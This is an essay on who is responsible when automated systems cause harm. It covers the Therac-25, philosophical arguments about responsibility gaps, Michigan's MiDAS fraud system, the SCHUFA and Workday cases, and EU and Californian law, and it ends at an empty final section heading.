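In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that computers help to cause: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Her main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and some of the patients died. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

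The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to an outcome that none appears responsible for it. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, but Leveson and Turner (1993) show in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the software was only part of the cause. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept patients safe if the software failed. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software. The Therac-20's software turned out to have related faults, which had injured nobody because of the locks. So the programmer's mistakes became deadly only because other people had left out the protection. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* warns readers not to stop at the conclusion that the programmer made serious mistakes.

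Machine learning involves even more people. One team may define the task and choose the data, another may train the model, and another may monitor its performance after release. These teams often start from a model that several teams at another company trained. Cooper and colleagues think people can still trace harm through all these stages. They recommend checking each stage separately, since an auditor who sees only the finished product may not be able to tell whether a bias came from the data or from the choice of model.

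Gotterbarn disliked the word "bug", and Nissenbaum objected to treating errors as the inevitable "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". AECL's analysts treated errors similarly in their 1983 safety analysis, assuming that testing had reduced programming errors and leaving out any that remained. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. Leveson and Turner accept that good engineering practice cannot prevent every software error, but they consider such practice the least a company should do. They also say that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements rather than faulty code. The benefit program's error was a requirements error if nobody specified how old a wage record could be.

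This excuse is more plausible for a learning system, because no such system is always right. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate, whose developers respond to each wrong diagnosis by saying that they expected some errors. If it screens 10,000 people, they should expect about 600 wrong results. They chose to sell the detector knowing that it would harm people, even though they didn't know which people. People can also stop accepting a harm as inevitable. Many researchers, for example, developed methods for reducing discrimination by learning systems instead of treating it as a fact of life.

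People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps to cause a death but intends nothing. A more sophisticated version blames mathematics or chance. When journalists reported racial bias in a program that predicts reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one by which the program looked unbiased. The definitions do conflict, but somebody chose which one to satisfy. Similarly, the accuracy of a tumour-detection model can vary with the order of its training examples. A developer who blames chance for a missed tumour still decided how many versions to train and which one to release.

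AECL insisted that its machine could not be at fault. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. By then it had investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, and a patient in Georgia had sued it. A month later it gave a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same assurances and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

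Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. AECL claimed proprietary rights to the Therac-25's software design, but it still faced liability because patients could sue. In one lawsuit, however, none of the AECL employees the lawyers questioned could say anything about the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. A settlement can compensate a patient but end the inquiry before she learns what happened.

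### The argument for a responsibility gap

If Nissenbaum is right, people could remove these barriers and find out who was responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some harms they would find nobody. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must be able to foresee how it will behave and to make it behave differently.
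2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as on what its developer wrote, and some systems keep changing their own rules while in use.
3. The developer therefore cannot foresee or prevent some of what the system does.
4. The person who operates the system cannot do so either, since she did not make it and often cannot inspect what it has learned.
5. The machine is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.

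Nobody can therefore fairly bear responsibility for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Matthias thought society would have to stop using these machines or accept the gap in responsibility, and he did not consider stopping realistic.

The second step applies less to a frozen model than to one that keeps learning in use. The developer can test a frozen model on thousands of cases before release and learn a good deal about how it behaves. Testing won't reveal every error, so a weaker version of the third step still holds. Most of Matthias's critics focus on the first step, because it doesn't specify what the person has to control. A developer who can't control a particular output may still have full control over whether anyone gets to use the system.

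In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises Sparrow's reasons for thinking nobody could be responsible. The programmers could not fully predict or control the weapon's actions, and the commanding officer's orders did not determine them. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

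Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concluded that people should not use the machines. His premise was that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. This makes his argument stronger for weapons than for medicine. Patients already die from errors for which nobody is to blame, and few people think this makes it wrong to run a hospital.

Nyholm also discusses John Danaher's worry about a "retribution gap". When a machine hurts someone, people will still want to punish somebody, even if nobody deserves it. One danger is that they will punish whoever was closest to the machine, such as the reviewer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

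### Answering for the decision to release

Nyholm points out that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. Someone who uses a dangerous machine that she knows acts at random can reasonably be held responsible for the harm, even though she could not have predicted it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also looks to earlier decisions, since it requires that an outcome be traceable to someone who understood what the system could do. A developer who releases a system knowing that it is unpredictable can be held responsible for that decision.

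Suppose two companies sell diagnostic programs, and each program makes an unexpected error that kills a patient. One company skipped most of its tests to release the program before a competitor. The other tested for a year, found that its program made a third as many serious errors as doctors, told hospitals what it still did not know, and kept watching for problems. Both deaths resulted from a decision to release, but only the first company's decision was wrong. Blaming the second company would mean blaming it for a choice that probably saved lives.

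Tracing therefore justifies blame if the company released the program carelessly. If it took care, Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for the death. But the company can still be answerable to the second patient's family. Because it chose to expose patients to this risk, the family can ask it to explain what happened and correct the program. They may also have a claim to compensation, which need not depend on fault.

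Tracing also does little to establish *how much* blame a developer deserves. A company that skips one minor test may kill nobody or a hundred people, depending on luck. In a large company, the decision to release may itself be spread across many people, if the engineers report to a safety team that advises a committee, and the committee assumes that the engineers would have objected. The company can prevent this by recording who approved the release and what evidence that person had.

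### People who supervise machines

Nyholm thinks that writers on responsibility gaps exaggerate how independent machines are. An automated car does not choose its destination, and somebody can usually stop it or change its software. He describes the car and the people around it as collaborators in a hierarchy. To show who is responsible in one, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and directs it. We would hold the adult responsible, because the child is not yet a fully responsible agent.

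Nyholm compares two accidents from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus. Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but emphasised that the customer is "always in control and responsible". On Nyholm's account, the driver is responsible if he supervises the car and can take over, while the engineers are responsible if they monitor the car and update it to behave as they prefer. Many cars have both kinds of supervisor. Nyholm does not settle how to divide responsibility between them, but he suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who broadly understands how it works.

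For the benefit program, these questions point to both organisations. The agency can stop the program, and the program applies the agency's policy on refusals. The software company understands how the program works and chose how it treats old records. If the company also monitors the program and sends out updates, it is a supervisor too. If it sold a finished copy and has no further access, it is not a supervisor, but it is still answerable for what it sold.

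It is reasonable to expect someone who supervises a machine to explain what it did. Supervision justifies blame only if that person had a real chance to notice the problem and act on it, which overloaded reviewers often lack. Nyholm also accepts that a genuine responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. Even then, one could ask who released it.

### Whether the gap is new

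In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible process in which people respond to harm in many ways, and thinks it can cover new technologies too. Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He argues that it is unclear when such gaps would arise, and that the main reasons for worrying about them are weaker than they seem.

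Harm without blame existed before computers. A doctor may prescribe the right drug and lose the patient to an allergy that nobody could have detected. Her colleagues will want to know what happened, and the hospital may change its procedures, but nobody has to be at fault. People can respond in the same way if a learning system causes a death that careful testing could not have prevented.

This kind of harm may become much more common, even if it is old. When a caseworker misreads a wage record through carelessness, the claimant can blame him. If an agency replaces him with a program that its developer tested carefully, the same mistake may be nobody's fault. The program may make fewer mistakes, in which case claimants are better off overall. Still, fewer of the remaining victims will have anyone to blame, and they may find it harder to get an apology or an admission that someone wronged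 them. Tigard and Königs give good reasons not to panic about this, but an agency that accepts their arguments still has to assign someone to explain the mistake.

### Naming someone in advance

An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A high-ranking person would accept responsibility for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding the office, even if nothing else connected her to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

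This works well for answerability. A general can promise to explain the robots' actions, hear complaints and stop using them if necessary, and she can be blamed for breaking that promise. But agreeing in advance probably can't make her guilty of a massacre she could not have predicted or prevented. If a court imprisoned her for it, she would look more like a volunteer scapegoat than a criminal. So the proposal fills Sparrow's gap only if a just war requires someone to answer for each death, rather than someone who deserves punishment for it.

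Compensating victims is easier than settling who should answer for the harm. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to make everyone who uses an automated car pay a tax or buy insurance. All the users create the same kind of risk, and only bad luck separates those whose cars hurt someone from the rest. A common fund would pay the victims without blaming any of the users, but it would not give the victims an explanation of the crash.

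Cooper and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Mark Bovens, write that such an arrangement has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the benefit case, the agency could name an official who must explain any refusal to the claimant within two weeks of a complaint. The software company could name an engineer who must explain the program's errors to that official. Naming these people would help the claimant only if both had access to the program's logs and the official had the power to reverse a refusal.

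### What the IBM slide leaves out

People often settle this question by citing a slide, apparently from a 1979 IBM training presentation. Its author reasoned that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The original seems to be lost, and the slide circulates online as a photograph.

Kuflik would accept the premise, at least for the computers of 1979, and one can also grant that someone must be accountable for every management decision. But the conclusion follows only if no person is accountable when a computer makes a decision, and often someone is. A shop manager might let a program decide, in Moor's broad sense, what stock to order every night, and still answer to her own boss when the shelves are empty.

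A person can be responsible for decisions she didn't make herself, as managers routinely are for their subordinates' decisions. Unlike a program, though, a subordinate can also answer for his own part. A manager who replaces ten buyers with a program loses ten people who could have explained their choices, so she has to be able to explain more herself.

The slide therefore supports a narrower rule, that nobody should let a computer make a management decision unless a person stays answerable for it. In an online discussion titled *A computer can never be held accountable*, one participant suggested that the law should identify the people who are fully accountable for a machine's decisions. Another replied that most legal principles exist to reduce liability, and gave incorporation as an example. He exaggerated, but organisations do have reasons to avoid naming who is accountable.

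### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide on its own that people had committed fraud. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, determined whether the claimants had committed fraud, and collected money by intercepting their tax refunds and garnishing their wages.

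According to the appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), when MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and room for comments. It found fraud if she chose certain answers or did not reply. It then sent notices of the finding, and she had 30 days to object before the finding became final. The plaintiffs had all stopped receiving benefits by the time MiDAS flagged them.

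Some of the discrepancies came from income spreading, which means dividing a person's earnings evenly across a period if nobody has supplied weekly figures. Suppose a man earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Spreading his income makes it look as if he earned $400 every week, including the nine for which he truthfully reported no earnings. If he then misses the questionnaire, MiDAS will find that he committed fraud.

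Sources give different numbers of victims, mainly because the state reviewed the fraud findings more than once. A 2016 review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% were wrong. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that a larger review in 2017 covered 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, of which 85% were wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* probably bases its count of over 34,000 falsely accused people on that review. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. That is a lower error rate than the software's alone, although the cases may have differed, but it is still so high that removing the software would not solve the agency's problem with false accusations.

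MiDAS used logic trees that people had designed, and it did not learn. Anyone who read the trees could have foreseen that the system would label a person who never saw the questionnaire a fraudster, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it. Claimants still spent years trying to hold someone responsible for the findings, and the reasons this was difficult are much closer to those Nissenbaum gives.

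#### Who specified it and who built it

The agency hired CSG Government Solutions to manage the project and FAST Enterprises to build the system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), the state relied on CSG's expertise to write the request for proposals, which required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue findings when someone did not respond. The agency adopted CSG's recommendation to use income spreading in cases without credible earnings information, but did not follow its advice that the questionnaire should make clear it concerned fraud.

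FAST adapted its existing software, configured almost all of MiDAS, trained the staff and maintained the system after launch. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees helped write the forms. The company had told the state that its product would comply with the relevant laws. Michigan law at the time required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the court thought it obvious that MiDAS was not a representative.

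Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, when MiDAS was already running. She could approve any change to it, and the forms carried her name under the words "authorized by". She testified that she was unaware of any issues with the system. But in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic findings switched off. The next month, she disputed the US Department of Labor's view that federal rules forbade them. Stephen Geskey, who directed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. The record is unclear on whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. He also drafted the agency's letter defending automatic decisions.

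#### The claims against them

Five claimants sued the contractors and several officials. FAST argued, among other things, that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue under the civil rights statute. The court called this an attempt to deflect blame onto the computerised system and repeated a line from an earlier ruling, "MiDAS did not create itself". CSG and FAST both argued that the agency had made the final decisions. The court answered that a company can be liable for harm that someone else directly inflicts if that person's actions were foreseeable. It ruled that a jury could find either company liable, but did not decide whether they were. It also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith.

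The court dismissed the claims against three officials who had worked on collections and related matters, and denied the claimants permission to sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. In June 2023 the appeals court also ended the case against Moffett-Massey and Geskey. Officials have immunity from such claims unless they violated a clearly established right. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and the judges knew of no precedent that clearly made this procedure unlawful. They did not decide whether the notices were good enough. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, reports that the panel was split and sharply criticised the state's use of the system. The claims against CSG and FAST were still pending then, almost ten years after the system's launch.

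Claimants had more success against the state itself. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

#### Responsibility under each reply

Responsibility falls differently under the philosophical replies than in the courts, because the replies are not limited by immunity or by who sued whom. The table applies them to the evidence in the court records. Its third column uses the ordinary standards for blame, which would be enough if Tigard and Königs are right.

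| | Decision to release | Supervision | Ordinary blame | Named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSG | Helped to specify automatic findings | Monitored the project and the system's performance | Substantial, if it saw the risk to claimants | Answers to the agency for its advice |
| FAST | Built and delivered the system | Maintained it after launch | Depends on how much it knew and influenced | Answers for its promise of legal compliance |
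| Moffett-Massey | Not the launch, but leaving it on until August 2015 | Strongest, since she could change it or switch it off | Substantial, if warnings reached her earlier | Her name was on the forms |
| Geskey | Little, if he advised against the logic trees | Some, through the policy unit | Less for the launch, more for defending it later | Answers for the unit's policies |
| Collections staff | None | None over the findings | Little, since they knew little and could not stop it | Had no power to correct a finding |
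| State of Michigan | Bought the system and chose to use it | Employed everyone who could stop it | Shared among its officials | Pays compensation |

FAST is the hardest party to judge. On Nyholm's account, the agency seems mainly responsible, because MiDAS carried out its policy. Tracing assigns more responsibility to FAST, because the company built a system that could take someone's wages for not answering a letter. FAST could reply that a contractor is entitled to assume a state agency knows the law on unemployment benefits. That would be a reasonable excuse for a subtle legal error. It is weaker here because the design's effect on people who had moved house was easy to foresee, and weaker still because FAST sold the product as legally compliant.

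Moffett-Massey's case shows why naming someone in advance is not enough. Every claimant could read who had authorised the form, but this gave Moffett-Massey no way to reach the director and gave the director no reason to look at her file. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop a collection. When people called her unit with questions about the finding, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

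## When the law treats the maker as the one who decided

The contractors in the Michigan case argued that the state agency had made the final decisions. Companies that sell scores and rankings often defend themselves this way. The European Union's highest court rejected one version of the defence in 2023, and a federal judge in California has let a large discrimination suit go ahead despite another version.

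### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts how a German bank refused a loan to someone known as OQ because of such a score. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase some data and explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

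The dispute was over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to, and each comes with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for example, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

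SCHUFA could escape Article 22 if it had only prepared a decision that the bank then made. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The court's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR, and can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling OQ.
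3. The score seriously affected OQ, because the German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse in almost every case.

So calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the ruling that Michalsons reproduces. This is true even if the bank itself issues the refusal. According to the National Law Review, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice.

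The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made the decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. This resembles the moral argument that developers owe more because they know things their customers cannot find out. The credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

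Oddly, SCHUFA's duty depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses everybody who scores below 90, while another treats the score as one of ten factors. SCHUFA calculates the score the same way for both, but under the ruling it makes a decision only about the first bank's applicants. This fits Moor's view that people confer the power to decide, since the first bank has conferred it and the second has not. But SCHUFA may not know how a bank uses the score, and the court did not define how heavily the bank must rely on it for the score to count as a decision.

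A more important limit is that the GDPR's main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA holds the data and calculates the scores itself, but a company that writes a scoring program and sells it to banks to run on their own computers is usually not a controller. The ruling does not apply to such a company, even if it chose every weight in the formula. In the benefit case, Article 22 would probably bind the agency but not the software company.

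The CJEU went further in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

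Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon a general ban on fully automated decisions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also seem to have been reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a Council draft from early 2026 appeared to remove the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until then,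 the current article and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent*. American employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Mobley had not applied to work at Workday. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent of the companies that rejected him.

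In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday acted as its customers' agent. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency", as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. The agent theory survived because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Lin relied on Mobley's allegation that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. An employer that tells a program to reject everyone without a forklift licence has made the decision itself, but the program's maker has a larger part in the decision if the program learns from past hiring whom to recommend. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability,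 and that the federal agency enforcing these laws supported the theory.

Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims proceed, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* explains. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Suppose a screening program advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 1,000 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 70% of the white applicants' rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80%, as a rule of thumb, as evidence of adverse impact. The defendant can still win by showing that the screen is job-related and necessary for the business. Otherwise it is liable, even if its engineers never thought about race.

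In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which let other applicants join, and more than 15,000 did. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive, but the age claim was still in the case in November. In June Lin ruled that California's law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, and allowed a claim that the software used "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment to proceed, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

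In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone the tools had screened. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening architecture for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. In the two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions. It says two different companies built the three challenged features, and each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

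In these arguments, Workday resembles a triage company that lets each hospital set its own threshold. If employers configure the tools very differently, Workday has given them some of its control, and one trial could not fairly settle every applicant's claim. But a shared scoring method can still treat a group unfairly no matter where employers set the cut-off. The plaintiffs would have to show that with data, and Workday says the data they obtained do not record applicants' ages.

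Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone is therefore poor evidence that the software affected the outcome. But the similar outcomes don't show that the software was harmless, because most applications fail everywhere. Testing for harm would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the feature.

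Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its tools discriminated. If Lin breaks up the age group, Workday wants the group's members to remain free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few of them could afford to, since each would need lawyers and a statistician for a claim over one lost job.

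### What the AI Act asks of each party

In the European cases and Mobley's suit, courts consider after the fact who made a decision. The EU's AI Act instead divides duties in advance. It defines the *provider* as the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage, screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and assessing claims for public benefits. The Act divides the main duties for these systems as follows.

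| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies foreseeable risks and tests the system before release | If a public body, assesses the effect on people's rights before first use |
| Data | Makes sure training and test data suit the purpose | Makes sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Information | States the system's accuracy and known limits in the instructions | Follows the instructions and tells people it is using the system on them |
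| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| After release | Monitors performance and corrects faults | Monitors use, suspends it if a serious risk appears, and informs the provider |

Article 14 requires the provider either to build oversight measures into the system or to specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must enable a reviewer to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

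The Act's division of duties matches the moral one quite well. Each party gets the duties only it can carry out, and the other's duties don't excuse it from its own. If the woman lost her benefit because of an old wage record, the agency may have failed in its duty over input data, and the software company may have failed to warn that the program did not check dates.

The match is worst where responsibility depends on how the two parties' work combines. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch at their normal workload. There is evidence that people miss most errors in a system that is usually right, so the woman might still lose her benefit to an error even if both parties were careful, with the provider supplying a clear screen and the deployer a trained caseworker.

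The Act also has an exemption for systems that only prepare a decision or perform a narrow procedural task without materially influencing the outcome. This exemption looks like the loophole that the CJEU closed for SCHUFA, but systems that profile people for one of the listed uses cannot rely on it, so most scores for applicants, borrowers and claimants remain high-risk.

The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build products on the model. A deployer can also become a provider. If the agency started using a general-purpose chatbot to decide who was eligible for benefits, it would take on the provider's duties, because it would have given the system its high-risk purpose.

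None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but in May the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A company can therefore sell a benefit program in the EU for another year without meeting Article 14, but the delay does not change its moral reasons to design for oversight.

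### Software as a defective product

Authorities can fine companies that break the AI Act, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them that right for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which people disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

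The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release.

Suppose the triage program fails to flag a patient with a dangerous illness, and he dies in the waiting room. Under strict liability, his family must show that the program was defective, but they don't have to show that anyone at the company was careless, or what the engineers knew or intended. A program that misses 20 of 200 ill patients is not defective merely because he was one of the 20. The court would still have to make a value judgement about how many misses are too many, and whether the company should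 have chosen a different threshold.

Several other rules in the directive respond to problems that philosophers had described:

- **Updates.** A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under its control.
- **Secrecy.** A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
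- **Disclaimers.** A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the warranty disclaimers that Grodzinsky and colleagues found ironic would not help it.
- **Many hands.** The company's liability does not shrink because a hospital also contributed to the harm. The maker of a defective component, which could be a general-purpose model, can be liable alongside the company that built the product.

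The directive also makes breaching the AI Act more expensive for providers, because the court presumes that a product was defective if it violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Neither financial loss nor discrimination qualifies by itself. The woman who lost her benefit, OQ and Mobley would therefore all get nothing under it, although the decisions made about them are the kind most people now face. The Commission had proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but it withdrew them in 2025.

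The law and the moral argument also differ over volunteers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who gives away a triage program is not liable under it to patients the program injures. The exemption makes sense as policy, since few people would publish free software if one bug could bankrupt them. If a company builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product, the company is liable for the defect.

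### Bans on deciding by machine alone

Some laws forbid certain automated decisions, however accurate they are. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer cannot use any output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

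All these duties fall on the employer. The law does not name software vendors, so a company could sell a program that fires people automatically and leave its customers to break the law by using it. The penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

The corroboration rule is also weak because it lets the reviewer check the output against the same data that produced it. If a delivery company's program recommends firing a driver because a faulty GPS log shows him arriving late, a manager who checks the log will find that it supports the recommendation. The law lists better sources, such as witness interviews and personnel files, but does not require any of them.

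It would not have helped Mobley either, because it does not cover hiring. The legislature had passed a bill in 2025 that covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed it as "overly broad".

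Another of the new Californian laws, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. It also applies to the deployer. Illinois's therapy law can apply to a developer, but only one that itself offers the therapy to the public. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans a few practices altogether, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. Since February 2025 it has been illegal in the EU to sell a system for this purpose as well as to use one.

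Banning only the use makes sense for a product that also has legitimate uses, such as a program that summarises attendance records, but less sense for one designed to make the forbidden decision. An employer has to learn the law and resist using a feature it has paid for, while the developer could have prevented thousands of violations by leaving the feature out.

### What liability leaves undone

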